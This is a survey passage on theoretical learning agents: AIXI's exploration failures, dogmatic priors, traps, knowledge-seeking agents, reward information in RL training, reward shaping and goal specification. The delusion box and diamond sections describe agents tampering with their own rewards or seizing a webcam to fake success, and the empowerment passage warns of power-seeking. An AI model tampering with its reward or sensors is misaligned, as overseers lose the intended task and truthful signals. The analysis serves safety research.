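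Even an agent that can always go back may stop exploring too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having already come. With a discount rate of 0.9, and values scaled so that the maximum is 1, trying the uncertain action at once is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up, even though the rewards might begin at step 101.

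Laurent Orseau proved that any agent of AIXI's type can stop exploring for good and miss a higher reward, which he called the "good enough effect". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents the proof. In one possible world, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring leads to a long stretch without reward. An agent that kept exploring would learn that doing so lowered its reward, so at some point it must stop for good. A second world is identical up to that point, but afterwards the action the agent has given up leads to a reward of 1. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so in the second it keeps getting 0.5 when it could get 1.

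AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it need not learn the rewards of actions it never tries. Hutter had written in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". A weaker property holds instead. Genewein and colleagues state that no agent earns more than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, when the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. This is consistent with Orseau's result, because an agent can do as well as possible on average and still do badly forever in the world it is in.

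### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, which depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine that runs them. The choice of machine seems minor, and for pure prediction it hardly matters. One machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence that some program generates.

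The choice of prior can greatly affect what a learner does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy π, such as always pressing the same button, there is a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π for as long as it expects π to earn more than some small reward ε. This prior still gives every computable world some probability.

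The proof starts from ξ, a mixture of all computable worlds weighted by some prior. Leike and Hutter then define another world, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ would. Once the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. The probability of ν stays at ½ ÷ (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε), and that of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Values are scaled so that the best possible value is 1. Departing from π has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has a value greater than ε by assumption, so the agent keeps following π.

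If ε is 0.01, the agent gives hell a probability of about 99% and will stick to any policy π that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum. This is the irreversible trial from the previous example, with p below 1% and no safe way to find out more. The agent might try something else only if the expected reward from π falls so low that it has little to lose.

Leike applied the result to a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of a binary digit. If the policy π guesses every third digit correctly and the others wrongly, an AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior will do the same and score worse than random guessing. This failure depends on looking ahead, which usually makes learning more worthwhile. An agent that cared only about the next reward would avoid it, because expected punishment later could not affect its choice.

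The construction is artificial, and no sensible designer would choose such a prior on purpose, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes it. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator may not exclude it. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, or about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The length of the translator that the standard machine needs depends mainly on how complicated π is, so it is fairly short when π is simple. Leike also pointed out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

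Leike and Hutter found another bad prior for agents with a finite lifetime. It mixes the labels of the actions so thoroughly that the agent believes none of its actions will affect its rewards within its lifetime. It therefore rates every policy as equally good, and even a demanding goal gives it no reason to study rather than stay idle. Both results count against the claim that an initial goal is sufficient. The learner has unlimited computing power and rules out no computable world, yet its prior can still prevent it from learning.

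### Becoming optimal and meeting every trap

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every world of a given class, the difference between the best value obtainable from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero over time. The strong form requires the difference itself to shrink to zero with probability 1, while a weak form requires this only of its average over time.

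Asymptotic optimality depends only on how well an agent can do from its current position, so an agent can meet it even after an irreversible mistake. Leike describes two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever, and in the other the results are reversed. No policy can be sure of choosing correctly in both. An agent that chooses wrongly still counts as optimal, because it can no longer get a reward above 0.

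Cohen and colleagues showed that even this lenient standard is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, and its actual world never offers a course of action whose value approaches the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption), then with probability 1 any given event will eventually either happen or pass out of the agent's reach. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world anyone with ordinary freedom of action has the means of self-destruction.

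The proof relies on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose an agent carries out some plan nine times and never does so again. Some computable world matches its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. The agent would fall short of the optimum in that world forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt. If a plan remains available and has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

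Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried, and so could never be sure. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions by experiment. Leike's thesis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with summarizing the dilemma: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. Given this dilemma, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks more sensible, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

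Thompson sampling is a simple way to get the extra exploration. The agent picks a possible world at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns to them, acts for a while as though that world were the true one, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available shrinks to zero.

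In the example of the two options, an agent that gives the unknown option a 10% chance of success would try it in about one period out of ten, whether or not it could go back afterward. If it could go back, it would lose one period's reward after a failure and learn to avoid the option. If it could not, it would still try the option sooner or later, and nine times out of ten it would earn nothing forever after, yet it would still be asymptotically optimal by the definition.

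Leike proves a stronger guarantee for worlds in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. If the agent's discounting also meets some further conditions, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward lost in comparison with the best policy, and sublinear means that the average loss per step goes to zero. Hutter had also shown that an agent without added exploration becomes optimal if it knows from the start that its world has finitely many states and that it can always get from any state to any other, and if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. These theorems come closest to supporting the sufficiency claim, but they rely on a suitable prior and a world in which no mistake is permanent.

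Randomness can also take the place of careful reasoning about what to explore. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling the world that produces them. It is the first such agent proved to come close to optimal in worlds this general. At every step it has a fixed chance of acting at random, and it could not succeed without some randomness. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no policy that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. The proof for AIQI also assumes that its prior gives some probability to the true pattern of its rewards. A fixed chance of random action is dangerous, however, because the agent will eventually carry out any short fatal sequence of actions that stays within reach.

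Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor take the risks of exploring. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its action, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot. The mentor need not be an expert. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. In a small simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and its designer has to supply one, just as Turing's child machine needed a teacher.

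### Agents that seek knowledge

Hutter's 2012 article left open whether AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity. Orseau designed agents whose only goal is to satisfy curiosity. These knowledge-seeking agents use the same kind of prior and planning as AIXI, but they maximise a quantity that comes from their own beliefs.

What that quantity is turns out to matter a great deal. One version seeks entropy, which in practice means observations that it considers improbable. Another seeks information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in:

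information gain = entropy of beliefs before − entropy of beliefs after

Suppose that one button shows the result of tossing a coin that the agent already knows is fair. Another button always shows the same digit, either 0 or 1, and the agent considers each equally likely. The entropy seeker values every coin toss at 1 bit, however many it has seen, so it could watch the coin forever. It values the other button at 1 bit the first time and at nothing after that. The information seeker values the coin at nothing and the first press of the other button at 1 bit.

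*AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of these agents, compares three of Orseau's designs. Two of them, Square and Shannon, seek improbable observations. They become optimal by their own standards in worlds without chance events, but generally fail in noisy ones. The third seeks information gain and becomes optimal by its own standard in noisy worlds too. Leike's thesis describes another way an entropy-seeking agent can go wrong. If the agent considers it possible that the world will end, it can choose an action that reveals nothing and has an even chance of ending the world over one that would reveal which world it is in.

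The information seeker also overcomes AIXI's main weakness as a learner. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. It has no known reward to lose by exploring, so it never settles into a routine and stops investigating. In this sense, its goal is the clearest example of one that produces broad learning. But the goal was designed for that purpose, and the agent still depends on the same prior and unlimited computing power as AIXI.

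The information seeker's knowledge may also be of little use to anyone. It values one bit of information about the cause of a disease the same as one bit about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach, unless one of them leads to more discoveries. If its prior has finite entropy, it can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total, and it has no further purpose once that runs out.

Lattimore's BayesExp seeks both information and reward. It explores as an information-seeking agent does whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues reward as AIXI does. Because the total information is finite, its periods of exploration become rarer. This makes it weakly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon does not grow too fast, and therefore it also encounters the traps.

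Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that any version of AIXI that a real computer could run needs a separate incentive to explore, because it cannot examine every possible future. For this incentive they propose empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, and they warn that it may lead the agent to seek power. Their argument for a separate incentive is sound, but they also state that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any world to which its prior gives some probability. Orseau's theorem contradicts this, so the ideal agent can need an incentive to explore as well.

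### The delusion box

Reward-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents differ most when they can tamper with their own senses. In 2011, Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a device called the delusion box, placed between an agent and its world, that lets the agent replace its observations and rewards with any others it chooses.

A reward seeker can set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted rewards total 100, which no other activity can exceed. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent would use the box. An agent whose goal was to bring about a particular observation would also use it, because it could produce that observation directly. An agent whose goal was to predict its observations correctly would use it to make them perfectly regular. The knowledge seeker would not use the box, because it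 would already know what observations it was going to write and would learn nothing about the world from them.

Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not interfere with its rewards, because an agent that neglected everything else would soon die and lose its future reward. Ring and Orseau partly agreed. They argued that if damage to the agent's own program could end its rewards, a reward seeker with a delusion box would act like an agent whose only aim was to survive. It might then have to learn a great deal about threats to itself and its box. That supports the motive claim, since even a deluded agent would have reason to learn, but it would no longer care about the task its designer had rewarded.

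The box shows only that false observations do not satisfy this goal, because the goal depends on how observations change the agent's beliefs about the world. It does not show that a knowledge seeker is safe or useful. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of goals that assign a value to the agent's whole history and not just to a stream of rewards, and it includes Orseau's agents as special cases.

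The extension raises the question of how to value a life that may be cut short. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent. If the weight of a reward halves with each step and death is worth 0, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. That answer depends on the value given to death and on treating the missing probability in AIXI's prior, which comes from programs that stop producing output, as a chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance of what comes next. A designer has to settle such questions before the goal can determine how much danger an agent should accept for the sake of learning.

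The delusion box also exposes a simplification in AIXI, whose formula treats the agent as outside the world and connected to it only through actions and observations. AIXI is not computable, so its list of computable worlds cannot include one that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI with agents that belong to the worlds they reason about and predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. These agents can learn about others by treating their own behaviour as evidence of what similar agents will do. The guarantees still require that the possibilities the agent considers from the start include the true world, with the agent in it.

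The choice of prior remains open. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for a system meant to be useful in our world. They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from sources of interest and train a general predictor on it. They describe pretraining today's large models as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. Much of what such a learner knew before it received a goal would come from whoever produced and chose the data.

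## Mathematical results on learners with limited time and memory

AIXI considers every computable environment before each action. A real learner has limited memory and a limited number of attempts, so it matters how much it can learn from each attempt.

### A lock with 30 steps

Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of 30 moves, each left or right. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences. A learner tries sequences at random and receives a reward of 1 for the correct sequence and 0 for any other. It needs about 1.07 billion attempts on average, which would take 34 years at one attempt per second. If it never repeats a failed sequence, the average falls to about 537 million attempts.

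Now suppose the goal is still to open the lock, but a light comes on after each correct move and an attempt ends at the first wrong one. After each failure, the learner knows the right move at that point, because only one alternative is left. It can fail at most 30 times, so it needs at most 31 attempts, and 16 on average.

The difference can be expressed in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so it takes 30 bits to specify the sequence. If a learner succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

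H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a random attempt at the lock without lights, this is about 0.00000003 bits. With the lights, the learner collects 30 bits in 16 attempts on average, or nearly 2 bits per attempt.

The light does not have to be a reward, because a learner that could see how far it had got would have the same information. This supports Silver and colleagues' answer to Turing that an agent can learn from everything it observes. But the learner also needs a method that uses what it observes. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a learner moving at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant reward, while methods that deliberately seek out new situations have been proved efficient. These methods don't help if the lock shows nothing until it opens.

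### Information per reward

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning after pretraining them on text. The model writes an answer, often thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and a program marks it right or wrong. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits.

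*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares this with pretraining, in which a model can learn from every token. By its estimate, each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and on tasks that take a person hours it may provide less than 1 bit per million. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits matter more than others, as the essay notes. Whether an answer was right is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a website comment.

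Even successful training can involve a small total amount of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At 1 bit per attempt, the total is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 5.3 million attempts, worth at most about 660 kilobytes.

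In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model has to change to get better at mathematics. They froze a pretrained model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all its parameters were trained. On the easiest set, the model with the 13 added numbers scored about 91%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives both 76% and 88% as the model's score before this training.

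Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a course in mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and the reward made it use that ability more reliably. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Rewards supply few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern the wording of particular texts. Those few bits are enough when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they could not teach it a language from scratch.

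The shortage is worst when successes are rare. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit for the usual training method, which makes actions more likely if reward followed them. For any direction in which training might change the model, the signal-to-noise ratio from one attempt is at most the square root of the success rate. This limit is 0.1 at a 1% success rate and 1/32,768 for the lock without lights. Averaging n attempts multiplies the ratio by √n, so the number of attempts needed grows roughly as one divided by the success rate.

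Two training projects solved this problem by rewarding partial success. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer's command line. Complete successes were too rare for the agent to learn from, so it was rewarded for the number of checks each attempt passed. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a model sorting words into categories made no progress in 100,000 attempts when only exact answers earned a reward. When closeness in meaning also counted, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, but only the graded one produced steady learning. Someone had to write the checks for the first project and choose the measure of closeness for the second.

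Written comments can carry far more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a mark from 1 to 10 holds at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of feedback could hold about 17,600. The second figure is an upper bound that applies only if every string of tokens is equally likely, and real comments are much more predictable. The comparison still favours Turing's plan to teach mostly in language, provided the learner already understands the language.

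A pass-or-fail reward also scores all correct answers equally. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and wrong answers half the time. It can earn the maximum reward by always giving the first answer, or by giving all three in their original proportions, at 20%, 44% and 36%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that infinitely many policies earn this maximum. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which in theory favours keeping all three answers. But Dymetman argues that real models usually cannot represent that ideal policy exactly, and that training them to give more correct answers then tends to concentrate their output on a few of those answers. A model can therefore become more accurate while finding a narrower range of solutions, which counts against the hope that a goal will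 produce broad ability.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, which limits how far a better learning method can make up for scarce feedback. The theorem concerns search methods that never try the same option twice. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, all such methods perform equally well. For example, if every sequence is equally likely to open the lock without lights, any order of trying them takes about 537 million attempts on average. Wolpert had already proved related results for learning from examples.

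A learner therefore needs some assumption about its world before it can learn from experience. If every assignment of scores is equally likely, the scores it has seen contain no information about the rest, whatever its goal. This is an objection to the claim that a learner needs only an initial goal, if the claim is read strictly, because the learner must also be given the assumption.

The theorems do not show that a general learner is impossible in our world. They average over all assignments equally, and nearly all assignments have no pattern. For example, a rule that labels each of the lock's sequences good or bad could be any of 2 to the power 2³⁰ rules. Programs of up to a million bits can produce fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,001 of these rules, a vanishingly small share. A learner that expects its world to follow a short program, as AIXI does, performs worse on patternless worlds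 but better on worlds with patterns. The theorems do not settle whether one such assumption suits most of the worlds that people care about.

### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

A designer who knows that a learner has limits can also change its reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated the designer's measure of success from the reward that the learner receives. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward r that maximises

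expected value of U(behaviour of learner A after learning from r)

where U is the designer's own measure. The obvious choice is to set r equal to U, but for a limited learner that is often not the best one.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a learner lives on a grid of 6 by 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's measure counts only the steps on which the learner is not hungry. A meal prevents hunger for one step, and the learner cannot eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about 10 steps on average. Singh and colleagues tried many rewards based on hunger and thirst. The best ones gave a hungry learner more when it was not thirsty, even though thirst did not count in the designer's measure. A thirsty learner must drink before it can eat, and a reward for not being thirsty makes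 that connection easier to learn.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) traced this advantage to the learner's limits. For example, a learner that looks only one step ahead might choose at each step between taking 1 point and starting a three-step route that ends with 10. Given the designer's own reward, it takes 1 point each time and earns 3 points in three steps. If the designer adds 2 points for each step along the route, the learner follows it and earns the designer's 10 points. A learner that could look three steps ahead would follow the route without the added points. If a learner already finds the best policy for the designer's own goal, no substitute goal can produce a better result.

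This may be a reason to build curiosity into a learner even if its designer does not care about curiosity. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) justify a period of learning for its own sake because it leads to better adaptation across a wide range of problems.

But finding a good reward takes knowledge or further search. In part of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), the rewards come from a teacher who already knows the best policy, but most designers do not know it. Devidze also develops a learner that designs its own reward as it learns. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses two levels of learning. The inner level learns a policy from a mixture of the designer's true reward and hints, and the outer level adjusts the mixture according to how well that policy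 does on the true reward alone. If a hint is misleading, the outer level can reduce its weight to zero.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards carelessly can change what the learner ends up doing. If a robot earns a point each time it enters a corridor on the way to its destination, it may walk in and out of the corridor forever. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) found a way to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent progress. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives

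r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount rate. Entering the corridor now earns points, but leaving it costs points. Over a whole lifetime the added terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Each policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

For the lock, Φ could be the number of correct moves so far, reset to 0 when the attempt ends. With γ = 1, the first correct move earns a point, and the learner loses its accumulated points at the end. A failed attempt still totals 0 and a successful one still totals 1. The learner now gets feedback at every move, and the goal has not changed.

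Whether the feedback helps depends on the learning method. Gupta and colleagues show that shaping has no effect on the average update of a basic policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy according to the total reward following each action, and that it can make individual updates noisier. In the lock, shaping changes the total from any point onwards by an amount that depends only on the moves already made, so the change gives no information about the next move. A method that learns from each reward as it arrives can benefit. They also cite a proof by Eric Wiewiora that, for one such method, Q-learning, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with different estimates of how valuable each action is. This kind of shaping is therefore a way to give the learner prior knowledge. The optimal reward problem allows more freedom, since a reward can differ from the designer's goal in any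 way that improves the result, but it loses shaping's guarantee.

### Competence that requires knowledge

The results above concern how hard it is to learn from a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what an agent must have learned if it can already achieve many goals. The paper covers worlds with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

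They proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its world behaves. Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. The estimate of P obtained from the agent's choices has an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals with 51 subgoals and about 0.01 for goals with 5,001.

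The proof has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose that a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can press a red button and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and succeed if it opens more than k times. A competent agent will press blue when k is well below 70 and red when k is well above it, so an observer can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. From many such choices, the observer can reconstruct a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability of every transition.

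Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities. Even far-sighted agents may know little about very rare transitions.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea by training agents on records of random behaviour in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the world models recovered from their choices became more accurate. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe.

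The theorem strongly supports one part of the motive claim, because it shows that any agent that achieves many long goals must have knowledge of its world. In principle, the agent could use the same knowledge for new goals in that world. But the result depends on competence across many goals, and it does not show that a learner with one goal will become competent at that goal or any other. The agent also need not use the recovered model to plan.

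Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent without memory cannot be equally competent at every goal if it falls short of the best policy at all. For any fixed standard, there is some long goal at which it does worse. Small failures multiply over a long goal, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each subgoal has only 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 subgoals, and about 0.004% for 1,000. They therefore propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, so that its users can find out which parts of the world it understands well enough to plan with.

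### Exploring without a reward

A learner can acquire a reusable world model before anyone gives it a goal. Jin and colleagues divided learning into two phases. In the first, the learner explores without a reward. In the second, it can no longer act in the world and must use what it recorded to find a good policy for whatever reward somebody then gives it.

The method trains a separate policy to reach each state s at each step h. It does this by running an existing algorithm with a reward given only for being in s at step h. The learner then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens. It estimates the transition probabilities from these records. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's expected reward.

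Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The exploration phase takes a number of episodes proportional to

S²A / ε²

multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of an episode, and leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. With a reward known in advance, S replaces S². In a world of 1,000 states, preparing for every possible goal can therefore take about 1,000 times as long as preparing for one. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra factor in the worst case.

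Exploring without a reward adds less difficulty in worlds with more structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies worlds in which transitions and rewards depend linearly on a set of known features, and finds that exploring without a reward is then essentially no harder than exploring with one. However, the designer has to supply those features, which amount to a great deal of prior knowledge.

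This result is almost the reverse of the claim that an initial goal is sufficient. Jin and colleagues supply a learning method, a list of states and a world that restarts after every episode, but no goal. The learner can still learn everything it needs for any later goal, so in small worlds learning doesn't require an outside goal. In large worlds, the amount of experience needed soon becomes impossible to collect. A panel of 30 lights, each on or off, has about a billion states, so S² is about 10¹⁸. A learner in such a world has to choose what to learn about, and a goal is one way of choosing.

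### A world larger than the learner

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) called the general form of this problem the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is always bigger than the learner, so the learner could not store the best possible policy even with unlimited time. More powerful computers do not remove the problem, because the world also contains other computers and everything people do with them.

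*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the big world hypothesis precise by treating the learner as part of its world. The world is an unlimited computation, and the learner is a program running in one finite region of it. However big the learner is, the rest of the world is bigger, and the learner can observe only part of it.

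A learner that is too small to model its whole environment may do best if it never stops learning. Suppose a learner can store only one number and has to predict the daily temperature, which is 0 degrees all winter and 20 degrees all summer. The best fixed prediction, 10, is wrong by 10 degrees every day. If the learner instead predicts the previous day's temperature, it is wrong only when the season changes. A larger learner could store a calendar and stop learning, but the small one has to keep updating its prediction even though the seasons are perfectly regular.

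Lewandowski and colleagues built a goal around this idea, which they call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from the learner's past experience. They show that a learner with this goal, however large, does worse if it stops learning. In this sense, one goal can sustain learning indefinitely, though they chose the goal so that continued learning would be rewarded. The goal did not guarantee success in their experiments, where standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear ones sustained more of it as they grew.

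A learner can also keep learning forever without accumulating knowledge. The temperature learner loses its old number each time it stores a new one, so after a thousand years it knows no more than it did in its first week. Any learner with fixed memory eventually has to discard or compress something to make room. What it keeps will depend on its current goal, even if the person who set that goal would later have found what was lost more useful.

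## Difficulties of stating a goal for a system that has yet to learn

Designers usually think of goals in terms of concepts such as "useful", "healthy" or "diamond". A learner that starts from nothing has no such concepts, so the designer cannot use them to specify its goal. The designer can write a reward as a function of the learner's sensor signals, but a signal can fail to match what it was meant to indicate. The goal has to be in place before learning begins, but the learner develops the concepts needed to express it only later.

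### The diamond problem

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible in a complicated world, given vast computing power. Diamond has an unusually exact definition, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The goal therefore avoids the vagueness of a word like "useful", but it is still difficult to connect the definition to what a learner knows.

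*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, tries to give this goal to a version of AIXI. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that predicts sensor readings. A successful program might contain a complete model of the world, down to the atoms, but the designer has no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. The designer understands only the program's output, because it has to match the signal from, say, a webcam. The goal must therefore be a function of the signal, such as the number of diamonds in the picture. An agent with that goal could do well by seizing control of the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds, much as a reward seeker would use the delusion box.

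A neural network that starts with random connections poses the same problem. None of its parts represents diamonds yet, and nobody can know in advance which part will. The designer could let the network learn first and add the goal later, as Jin and colleagues do in small worlds, but their method relies on a list of states that both the designer and the learner can read. Without such a list, someone has to find the right concept within what the network has learned, and that concept may change if the network keeps learning.

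### Carrying a goal into a better model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes ontological crises, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

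In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. Its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell, which has a utility of 1, while the others have 0. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. To evaluate these five, it needs to map each one to the original four.

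De Blanc chose the mapping by comparing predictions. The agent can translate a cell in the new model into the old model, predict there what a move will do, and translate the result back. If the mapping is good, the answer will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A simple search for the mapping with the smallest total disagreement matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, each with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

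The mapping preserves the goal here partly because the right-hand end differs from the other cells in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same mapping would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The designer would have to decide whether standing in the middle should count as half a success, because that can't be determined from the structure of the two models. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation when there are many of them.

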